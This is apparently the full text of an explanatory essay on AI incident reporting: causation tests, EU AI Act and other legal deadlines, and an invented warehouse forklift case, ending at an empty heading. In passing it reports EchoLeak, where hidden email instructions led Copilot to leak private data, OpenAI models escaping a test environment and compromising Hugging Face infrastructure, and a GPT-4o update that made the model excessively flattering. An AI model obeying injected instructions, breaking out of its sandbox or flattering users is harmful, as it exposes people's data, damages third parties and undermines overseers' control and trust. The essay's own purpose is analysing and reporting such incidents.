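# Deciding within hours whether an AI system contributed to a harm

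## The decision and the evidence available in the first hours

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm (*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, 2024). The harms covered are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of laws that protect rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

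Some laws now require companies to report the most serious of these events to a public authority within days or even hours, although a proper investigation may take months. The company then has to judge whether an AI system contributed to the harm before anyone knows the cause. In that time, it can make a provisional finding that the system did or did not contribute. The finding is dated and states how confident the company is, and the company is prepared to revise it.

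### The warehouse accident

At 02:10 in an invented case, an AI agent that schedules warehouse traffic closes an alert about a blocked aisle and issues a new schedule that sends vehicles back through it. The night supervisor approves the schedule without reading it. Forty seconds later, an automated forklift injures a worker in the aisle. The forklift's proximity sensor, which should stop it when someone is in the way, has been faulty for a day.

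Nobody in the building knows yet why the agent closed the alert or whether leaving it open would have kept the forklift out of the aisle. An open alert might have rerouted the vehicles, or might only have put a warning on a screen.

One company trained the model the agent runs on, another built the agent and sells it, and a third runs the warehouse. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions of these roles from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The warehouse company is the deployer. The other two are both providers under the Act, one of a model and one of a system, so it is clearer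 to call the first the model developer and keep "provider" for the company that sells the agent.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. Here the tools would include the alert queue and the routing program. The agent's trace is the ordered record of what it received, produced and did at each step. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call this record an activity log in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They say a full log contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, any outside text the model read, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the tools' replies. It also includes times, identifiers and logs from the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. A full trace from the warehouse would show the alert exactly as the agent received it and whatever the model wrote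 before closing it. The reason it closed the alert might still be unclear, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, as Ezell and colleagues note.

### Presence, malfunction, contribution and liability

After an accident like this, people easily confuse four questions: whether an AI system was present, whether it malfunctioned, whether it contributed to the harm, and whether anyone is legally liable.

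Whether an AI system was present is usually the quickest question to settle. The Act's test is, roughly, whether a machine infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The scheduling agent meets this test. The forklift is a second AI system to ask about if its driving software learned from data to recognise obstacles, but probably not if it simply brakes when the sensor reading falls below a fixed value.

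For some purposes, it is enough that an AI system was present and someone alleges that it contributed to the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to its editors' paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The warehouse accident could be added on the basis of a morning news story. The OECD's definition is stricter because it requires that the system's development, use or malfunction *led* to the harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, the kind that providers must report, requires the same causal link.

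Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an AI system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended or if the system falls short of the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. This test does not refer to harm, and applying it requires knowing what the provider intended.

A system can contribute to a harm without malfunctioning. Suppose the provider designed the agent to close any blocked-aisle alert that no one renews within thirty minutes, and the manual explains this. The alert lapsed and the agent closed it. If an open alert would have rerouted the forklift, the agent's action helped cause the injury, yet an engineer comparing the agent with its manual would find nothing wrong. Paeth and colleagues point out that their database holds many events in which using an AI system led to harm without a technical failure.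 Malicious deepfakes are an obvious example, because the software does what its user wants.

An AI system can also malfunction without contributing to a harm. Suppose instead that the agent misread the alert as concerning another aisle and closed it. The provider should fix that malfunction. But suppose too that open alerts in this warehouse never reroute anything, that the old schedule had the forklift entering the aisle at the same moment, and that nobody was watching the screen where the warning would have stayed. Then the forklift, with its broken sensor, would have hit the worker whatever the agent did.

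Liability depends on duties, and often on fault, as well as on causes. The warehouse company might owe the worker compensation for running a forklift with a faulty sensor even if the agent had no part in the accident. Or the agent may have contributed even though its provider broke no rule. A company does not need to wait for its lawyers to settle liability, the slowest of the four questions to answer, before it says anything about contribution.

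### What would have happened otherwise

By the simplest test, the agent contributed if the worker would have gone home unhurt had the agent left the alert open and everything else that night begun the same. Paeth and colleagues describe causation this way, as harm that would not have occurred if not for the system's behaviour, and call the idea "inherently counterfactual". Lawyers and regulators have other tests.

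An investigator has to make the comparison separately for each suspected cause, and may find that several contributed. With a working sensor, the forklift probably would have stopped short. If the supervisor had read the schedule, somebody might have checked the aisle first. If the alert had stayed open, the forklift might have taken another route. Finding one cause, even one as obvious as the broken sensor, does not rule out the others. The supervisor's approval does not rule out the agent as a cause either. The European Commission's examples of indirect causation include an AI system that misreads a medical image and so leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis, even though the physician makes the final decision.

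The second night never took place, so no log of it exists. This is one reason some questions can't be answered however long the investigation runs. Paeth and colleagues distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A fact is unavailable if the person who needs it does not have it, though somebody else may. Nobody can now recover an unattainable fact, for instance because a device never logged it or someone destroyed or corrupted the log.

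A shift manager at three in the morning will not know whether an open alert reroutes vehicles. The provider's documentation probably covers this, and a phone call might be enough to find out. It may well be impossible to establish the distance between the forklift and the worker in the last second, because the instrument that should have measured it was the faulty one.

Some of the evidence was unavailable in the case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant give away private data. Ezell and colleagues tried to work out the causes from the public advisories but only partly succeeded. They could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. The activity logs and reasoning traces that might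 have shown which were not public.

Paeth and colleagues suggest that the answer to the causal question can be considered unattainable. Strictly, this is true of every accident, which is why they add that the same uncertainty has not stopped aviation or cybersecurity from running incident reporting. But some possible causes are easier to test than others, and an investigator in a hurry should consider them separately. An engineer can give the routing program the same vehicles and an open alert and see what route it produces. Rerunning the agent is less conclusive because a model may answer differently the second time, though several runs would at least show how often it closes the alert. The supervisor's decision cannot be rerun, and if asked next week what a careful reading of the schedule would have led to, the supervisor will answer knowing that somebody was hurt.

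### Who holds the evidence

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm. The same is true of the evidence about its cause. The table lists the evidence each party in the warehouse case could plausibly hold, assuming none is obstructive or unusually well prepared.

| | After two hours | After two days | After two weeks |
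|---|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | Memory of the aisle and of how the forklift moved; perhaps in no state to talk | A first account and a diagnosis | A clearer picture of the injury; a memory now mixed with other people's versions |
| Deployer (warehouse) | The forklift, camera footage, the approval record, the sensor's fault history, witnesses | Staff statements and any agent logs under its control | The same, less whatever routine overwriting or repair has removed |
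| Provider (agent) | Instructions, manuals and change logs; the trace, if it stores it; possibly no idea that anyone is hurt | The trace matched to the accident, and a view on whether the agent behaved as designed | Results from running the agent again |
| Model developer | Recent inputs and outputs of the model, if it keeps them; no knowledge of the accident | The same, once somebody asks | The same, with the deletion date approaching |
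| Authority | Little or nothing | Perhaps a first notice | Whatever it has asked the others for |

At two hours the deployer is in by far the best position, but nearly all its evidence concerns the forklift and the people, and it may know little about what the agent did. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which sets out the Act's requirements for deployers of high-risk systems, says they must keep automatic logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the warehouse may have the alert, the finished schedule and the supervisor's click, but nothing in between. It does have records of human oversight, which bear directly on why a supervisor approved a schedule unread. The same article requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

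Who holds the trace depends on how the provider set up the agent. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two arrangements for one commercial service, Claude Managed Agents. Transcripts of an agent's sessions normally persist until the customer deletes them, but if the customer hosts the agent, it stores the transcripts itself. The customer here would be the warehouse agent's provider, so the deployer might have to go through two contracts to get the record it most wants.

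The model developer may have a partial second copy of the trace, covering the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days. The standard period in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* is also 30 days for companies that use its models through its API. Exceptions include "zero data retention" agreements, under which the ordinary copy may not exist even in the first hour. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic was insisting on 30 days' retention for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining any of their data. Customers have good privacy reasons to want zero retention, but a provider that loses its own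 trace may then find no other copy.

These records cannot replace one another because they bear on different kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (how developers trained, instructed and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it encountered that day) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly). An instruction to close old alerts would be a system factor, and the provider's change log would show when it was added. An alert feed that left out the sensor fault would be a contextual factor, and the warehouse is the place to look for it. A misread aisle number would be a cognitive error and would appear, if anywhere, in the trace.

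Even full access may not settle the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although the company had all its own training records, it said only that several changes in combination "may have played a part", in an explanation that Ezell and colleagues cite.

More of this evidence becomes available over time, but some of it is also destroyed. Under the Act, a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes in the parts involved, overwritten data, disabled monitoring, and edits to log files or sensor data as alterations to watch for. Several of these are the first things a conscientious engineer does, and the provider wants to release a fix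 by morning. The rule applies to providers, but a warehouse can also destroy evidence. If it replaces the forklift's sensor at 03:00 and throws the old one away, a fact that was not yet available at 02:30 can no longer be obtained.

At 04:10, two hours after the agent closed the alert, warehouse staff can be nearly certain that an AI system was present. They cannot tell whether the agent malfunctioned, because they would need the provider's specification and probably the trace. They may be able to judge sooner whether it contributed to the harm, because they don't need to know why the agent closed the alert. They first need to know how an open alert would have affected the forklift's route, and the provider's night desk may be able to tell the shift manager that over the phone.

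## Finding which deadline applies and when it starts

The shift manager's phone call to the provider's night desk could start a deadline. Under some laws, a company must report once it has reason to think that its AI system contributed to the harm, and hearing that an open alert would have rerouted the forklift may be enough. Under others, the deadline runs from when the company learns of the harm, whatever it knows about the cause.

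The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems that people use for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, or that are regulated products or the safety parts of such products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the text. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets the exact deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises.

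California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover developers of the most capable models. Illinois passed its own law in 2026, and a developer active there has to check that law's limits separately.

Laws written for other purposes can also apply to an AI incident. In the EU, these include NIS2, the cybersecurity directive for essential services, and DORA, the regulation on technology failures in finance. In the United States, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes.

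| Law | Who reports | Time limit | What starts the clock | Incomplete first report? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | A likely causal link (report immediately); the outer limit runs from awareness | Yes | Disputable (see below) |
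| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Yes; updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Duty applies since August 2025; code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Yes; the developer may amend it | In force |
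| New York RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | A short statement is enough | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | Awareness of a significant incident | Yes | In force |
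| DORA | Financial entities | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major and at most 24 after awareness; second report 72 hours later; final report a month after that | The entity's own classification; the outer limit runs from awareness | Yes | In force |
| NHTSA order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | 5 days for the most serious crashes; monthly for some others | Notice of the crash | Yes | 2025 version |

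### Harm, cause and reasonable belief

Awareness of the harm is the easiest trigger to apply. Under the NHTSA order, a company has to report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any point in the thirty seconds before impact. Nobody needs to decide whether the system caused the crash, so a call from the police can be enough to start the reporting period. But the regulator also gets reports of crashes in which the software played no part, such as another driver running into a stationary robotaxi.

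The NIS2 deadline also runs from awareness, but specifically from when a company becomes aware of a *significant* incident. To know whether it is late, the company therefore has to judge how badly the event disrupted its services, or could have, but it does not need to know why the event happened.

A causal trigger sets a higher threshold. Under Article 73(2), a provider must report immediately after it has established a causal link between its system and the serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. If someone has died, the threshold is lower, and the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a causal relationship. The answer in the warehouse case may also depend on what "causal" means in these laws.

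The RAISE Act's 72 hours can start before a developer has concluded that an incident occurred, as soon as it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one did. If an engineer reads a log on Monday that plainly shows an incident, and the safety committee meets on Thursday to decide whether it was one, the 72 hours started on Monday. A provider under Article 73 could more easily argue that it had "established" nothing until the committee met. The SB 53 deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, which leaves room to argue about how much a developer must know to have discovered one.

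A legislator can limit the incentive to delay a judgement by adding a second deadline that does not depend on it, as DORA does. A bank must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The criteria for a major incident include how many clients it affected and how long the service was down, which the bank can usually estimate without knowing the cause.

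### The circle in Article 73(2)

Article 73(2) also sets two deadlines, but they are harder to reconcile. The provider must report immediately once a causal link is likely, and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly *leads to* a listed harm. Taken literally, this definition means that a provider cannot be aware of a serious incident until it knows that its system helped cause the harm. By then it already has to report immediately, so the 15-day limit would never matter.

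A more sensible reading is that the 15 days start when the provider knows of the harm and knows that its system was involved. If it still can't say on day 15 whether the system contributed, it files an incomplete report and says that the question is open. Under this reading, the outer limit has a practical effect. Article 73(5) also allows an incomplete initial report "where necessary to ensure timely reporting", which would be odd if providers never had to report before they were sure.

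A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be irreversible to count as a serious incident, and a company may well not know within two days whether it is. In its draft guidance of September 2025, the European Commission tells companies to submit an initial report anyway. It therefore accepts that the reporting period can run while part of the definition is unresolved. It does not say the same about causation, though the reasoning extends naturally to it.

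The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft template published with the guidance, doesn't specify which date counts for the deadline. It has separate boxes for the date and time at which the provider detected the incident and for the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". A provider could take the second box to mean that its time runs from when it realised it had to report, which could be weeks after it heard of the injury. It is safer to count from when the provider became aware of the incident, as the Act is worded.

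A second difficulty is that nothing in Article 73 requires the provider to find out whether its system contributed to the harm before the incident is reported. Article 73(6) requires it to investigate without delay "following the reporting of a serious incident". A provider that investigates thoroughly on the first day may establish a likely link by the evening and have to report at once. One that investigates less has up to 15 days, and on the literal reading it might never have to report at all. The provider, whose own product is under suspicion, therefore decides how soon the question is answered, although the Act's separate rules on monitoring systems after sale limit this a little.

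In practice, a provider should record when it first heard of the harm and count the deadline from then. If the deadline turns out to have started later, the provider will have reported early. But a report can attract regulators and lawyers, which may be why the Commission has said, about its template for general-purpose models, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It remains to be seen whether that principle will hold legally.

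### Twenty-four hours to tell the provider

The provider often hears of an accident second-hand and depends on the deployer for information. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

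If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting obligations. The draft counts a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, with no exception for weekends. This is the only criterion so far, though the draft has a placeholder for others. A warehouse company could therefore have to report on a system it did not build and whose trace it has never seen, because a small software firm did not answer its email on a Sunday.

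Together, these two periods can use up the shortest deadline. A deployer that takes 24 hours to write to the provider and then waits another 24 for an answer has used two days. If critical infrastructure is down and the two-day limit runs from the deployer's awareness, the limit expires just as the deployer learns that it must report the incident itself. The Act refers to awareness by "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer", but doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness applies. The draft does not settle this, because one paragraph counts the two days from awareness by the "provider/deployer" and another counts them from awareness by the provider alone. A deployer can avoid the problem by calling the provider in the first hour and preparing its own report while it waits.

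After the report, the draft would also have providers respond to the authority within a reasonable time, and within 24 hours at most. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

All of this is still a draft, as far as the public record shows. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September 2025 and had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Companies should check for a final version before relying on the 24-hour figures.

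### Whether Article 73 applies yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III of the Act), and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products (Annex I).

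However, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. The amended *Article 113* sets the dates, and anything it does not list applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, accordingly recorded incident reporting as applicable from that day to providers of high-risk systems covered by Section A of Annex I.

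This is formally right, but it is hard to see whom the duty binds. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. So practically every system in use in December 2026 is outside the high-risk rules for now, and some will stay outside them for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

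The recitals, in which the lawmakers explain their reasons, support the same reading. The lawmakers removed machinery from the full high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent duties, including incident reporting, into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. They chose this date "to avoid a legal gap". If Article 73 had already applied to providers of AI in machinery from August 2026, the change would have created a two-year gap.

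A provider of a high-risk system probably has no enforceable duty under Article 73 in December 2026, although an authority could argue otherwise. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to inform the provider does not yet apply, because that article is in the postponed part of Chapter III.

A provider can still report voluntarily if it can find out where to send the report. By late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum counted five countries that had notified the Commission of a designated contact point without reservation (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose notifications depended on a final national decision.

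The reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but that future ones may fall outside it.

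The Commission may ask for more information after a first notice to the AI Office. In November 2026, it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Carve-outs and overlapping duties

Even once Article 73 applies in full, many of the most obvious AI accidents will be reported under other laws. If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, its provider only has to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. If an AI system misses tumours on scans and a patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the EU's medical-device rules. If the system also misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in others, on a large scale, the manufacturer may have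 to report that separately under the AI Act.

The medical-device rules also have limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, but they explicitly require a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway, within the normal time. Article 73 would be easier to follow if it had the same rule.

A similar exception covers Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's draft applies this exception to critical infrastructure, where operators must report disruptions within 24 hours under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and also have duties under NIS2. The draft also applies it to finance, because of DORA. In one of the draft's examples, a system that decides where to cut electricity during shortages uses a proxy for household income and repeatedly cuts off poor districts. The discrimination is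 reportable under the AI Act, while the power cuts fall under the infrastructure rules.

The draft seems to apply this exemption too broadly. Article 73(9) exempts a system only if its *provider* has equivalent duties. In an electricity network, the company with duties under NIS2 is usually the network operator, which is the deployer, and the firm that sold it the software may have none. Yet the draft treats all AI systems for critical infrastructure as exempt. It also says that a provider should treat a severe, irreversible disruption caused by its system as a serious incident under the AI Act when it learns that a customer has reported the disruption under NIS2. A software vendor can't easily follow both instructions. Exempting all these systems would also leave very few incidents subject to the two-day limit for infrastructure.

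Article 73 does not cover some products. Cars, aircraft and ships have their own safety regimes, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI systems in them. Machinery joined this group in July 2026, so the Commission's draft is out of date where it uses machinery as an example of a product subject to Article 73. Article 73 still covers lifts and toys, and their makers may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and the rules for their sector.

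Other reporting duties can also apply. Organizations must report a leak of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in products with digital elements. One successful attack on an AI agent could therefore require several reports to different authorities, each with its own definition of an incident. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties interact.

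The recipient of the report can also change. A company or corporate group that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it generally reports serious incidents involving that system to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include systems related to regulated products and those for critical infrastructure.

### The clocks in the warehouse

If the warehouse is in an EU country and the accident happened on Tuesday 1 December 2026, Article 73 almost certainly does not apply. The high-risk rules have not started by that date, and they would not cover the forklift anyway because it is machinery.

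The scheduling agent is less straightforward. Annex III does not list vehicle routing, but the agent might still be a safety component of the forklifts. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can clear a blocked-aisle alert plausibly fits that description. It would then be a safety component of machinery, and Article 73 would not apply to it, for the same reason that it does not apply to the forklift.

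The only AI-specific deadline that could apply is for the model developer, the company that knows least about the accident. If its model carries systemic risk and it follows the code of practice, it has 15 days to report serious harm to health after it learns that the model was involved. If the agent's provider tells it on Friday 4 December, the initial report is due by 19 December, or by 14 December if the worker dies before then. Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the developer, and if nobody does, the reporting period may never start.

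The injury also has to be serious. Under the Commission's draft for high-risk systems, an injury is serious if it requires a hospital stay or temporarily impairs a body function. A broken wrist would probably qualify, but a bruise would not. Medical staff may therefore determine whether the injury is serious before anyone has examined the agent.

The other laws in the table are a poor fit. SB 53 covers events such as a developer losing control of a frontier model and someone being hurt as a result, which is quite unlike an agent closing an alert. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect for another month, and the NHTSA order concerns public roads. NIS2 might cover the warehouse company, depending on its business, but an incident is reportable only if it compromises data or network services. Evidence that an intruder had tampered with the alert feed would meet that condition and start a 24-hour clock.

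The shift manager's first deadline comes from workplace-safety law, which applies whether or not an AI system was involved. EU countries set their own deadlines. In the United States, after a work accident, an employer has 8 hours to report a death and 24 hours to report an employee's admission to hospital.

By August 2028, the machinery rules should contain a version of Article 73. The table shows how the clocks would run for the same accident on 1 December 2028 if those rules copied the article exactly and the Commission's draft still applied. It assumes that the agent counts as a safety component and the injury is serious.

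| What happens | Whose clock | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December, shortly after 02:10: staff find the injured worker | Deployer, to inform the provider | About the same time on 2 December |
| 1 December, 04:15: the night desk learns of the accident | Provider, outer limit of 15 days | 16 December |
| 1 December, 04:20: the night desk confirms that an open alert would have rerouted the forklift | Provider, to report a likely causal link | Immediately |
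| Alternatively, nobody answers the 04:15 call | Deployer, which takes over the provider's duties at 04:15 on 2 December | 16 December, counting from its own awareness |
| The worker dies on 9 December | Whoever has the duty to report, limit of 10 days | 11 December if the time runs from the accident; 19 December if it runs from the death |

The last row has two dates because Article 73(4) counts the deadline from awareness of "the serious incident" and does not specify what happens if an injury becomes a death. A company that has not yet reported by 9 December should work to the earlier date. The third row matters more in practice, because a five-minute phone call could turn a 15-day deadline into a duty to report that morning.

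## Choosing what counts as a contribution

If the night desk confirms that an open alert would have kept the forklift out of the aisle, almost any legal test of causation will count the agent as a contributor. The tests disagree if the old schedule would have sent the same forklift into the aisle at the same moment and an open alert would have changed nothing. In that case, whether anyone has to report the accident may depend on which test the law uses.

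### But-for causes and necessary elements

Lawyers call the question already asked about the warehouse the "but-for test": would the harm have happened without the suspected cause? It is the ordinary test in the law of compensation for injuries, and the strictest of the usual standards.

The but-for test fails when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two control programs each order the same valve to open, and either order alone would flood the tank. The tank would still flood if one program were removed, so neither program is a but-for cause, and each supplier can truthfully say that its product made no difference.

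The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s for cases like this, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. For the tank, one such set consists of the first program's order, a working valve and a full supply line. Another has the second program's order in place of the first's, so both programs are causes.

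Every but-for cause passes the NESS test, and so do some other causes. If 1,000 hijacked devices overload a hospital's server and 900 would have been enough, all 1,000 are NESS causes, but none is a but-for cause.

The NESS test works badly when the harm depends on somebody's decision. If a doctor gives a wrong diagnosis after software misreads a scan, the investigator has to list the conditions that were enough to make the doctor decide that way, and nobody can do that. A language model that answers differently from one run to the next raises the same difficulty.

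### Substantial factor and material contribution

Many US courts ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction describes this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. An optional sentence restores the but-for test by adding that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of tort law many US courts follow, helped spread the phrase "substantial factor" but later abandoned it.

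There is no agreed threshold for a "substantial" contribution. Suppose a triage system places a patient one position too low in the queue, and the patient dies after waiting six extra minutes. Two assessors who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether six minutes is trivial.

English courts use "material contribution" mainly for harms that build up. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker inhaled silica dust from two sources at work, and the employer was at fault for only one of them. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from that source, but the House of Lords held that he did not need to, because that dust had contributed more than negligibly to his disease. An AI scheduler that sets too fast a pace for warehouse staff might contribute to their back injuries in the same way over a year. The test is less helpful for a forklift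 collision, because the injury happens all at once and the AI agent either changed the route or did not.

Both standards are looser than the but-for test in some ways, but stricter in others because a court can use them to dismiss a but-for cause as too small to matter.

### Possible contribution and closeness in time

Under US rules, a medical-device manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The rules expressly include harm from user error. The manufacturer need not report if a physician, or someone else qualified to make a medical judgement, reasonably concludes that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. A company that is unsure therefore generally has to report.

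This standard works poorly for people who were likely to come to harm anyway. Suppose an AI system monitors patients with severe heart failure. Many of them will die while it is monitoring them, and in almost any of these deaths it might have raised an alarm too late. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that its database of device reports cannot by itself show how often devices cause harm.

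The loosest standard is closeness in time. In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers vehicles whose automation was engaged within thirty seconds of a crash, and it counts automation as "engaged" even if the system rejected an attempt to switch it on. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it learns of alleged facts that would meet the definition, for example from a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified them.

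The order still contains some causal judgement. A vehicle that touched nothing is "involved" in a crash if someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. When a vehicle with an automated driving system is in a crash with expected property damage of $1,000 or less and nothing more serious, the company reports it only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object. The company therefore includes a robotaxi bumping a parked car in its monthly report, but not another driver tapping a robotaxi from behind. Who struck whom is a crude substitute for causation, but a clerk can determine it quickly.

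The thirty-second rule misses causes that act earlier. If a driver-assistance system hands back control 45 seconds before a crash and leaves the driver confused, the crash falls outside the window. NHTSA also notes that under earlier versions of the order, some companies misclassified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

### The but-for test in the Commission's draft

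The draft guidance on Article 73 contains the only official explanation so far of what "causal" means in the EU AI Act's reporting rules. The Commission can still change the wording before the postponed high-risk rules start.

Under the draft's but-for test, a system's failure or deviation is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. The European Commission softens this test by adding, in brackets, "or reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". "Respectively" is probably a literal translation of a German word that can simply mean "or". If so, the draft has two thresholds, because an outcome can be reasonably likely without being more probable than not.

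The softened test adds a second allowance for doubt, because Article 73(2), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, already requires a report when a causal link is reasonably likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that open alerts reroute vehicles in the warehouse, and a 60% chance that rerouting would have saved the worker. The overall chance that an open alert would have saved the worker is then only 30%, so a provider that makes one overall estimate could conclude that the injury would probably have happened anyway and that it has nothing to report. If the provider instead applies the two tests in turn, it would first find that the worker would more probably than not have escaped if alerts do reroute vehicles. Since there is a 50% chance that they do, it could then conclude that a causal link is reasonably likely.

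The words "in its concrete form" also matter. Suppose a second forklift would have hit the same worker two minutes later. The agent is still a cause of the injury in its concrete form, because otherwise a different vehicle would have hit the worker at a different time. The phrase therefore covers some of the cases for which lawyers need the NESS test, those in which a backup cause would have produced the harm if the first had not. If the phrase is applied too strictly, nearly everything becomes a cause, because almost any change to the night's schedule would have shifted the collision by a second or two. The Commission has not explained how much detail belongs in the description of the harm. A workable limit would be to ignore differences that nobody would put in an accident report.

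An investigator also has to decide what to compare the accident with. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the comparison might be with software that finds it, or with a doctor who reads the scan without software and might also have missed it. The draft points to the first comparison, because the investigator removes the incident or malfunction. Article 73(2) instead refers to a link between the harm and "the AI system", which a provider could use to argue for the second. That argument would help any provider whose software replaced people who did the job badly.

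The Act also leaves "incident" undefined, and the Commission's draft describes it as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. Taken literally, this excludes harm that a system causes while working exactly as designed. If the provider built the warehouse agent to close every alert that no one renews within thirty minutes, closing this one was not a deviation. But the draft's examples of incidents include "unexpected system behaviour", and the warehouse may well not have expected the closure. The OECD's definition avoids the problem because it covers harm from the *use* of an AI system as well as from its malfunction, and the Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible.

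### Indirect causes and user error

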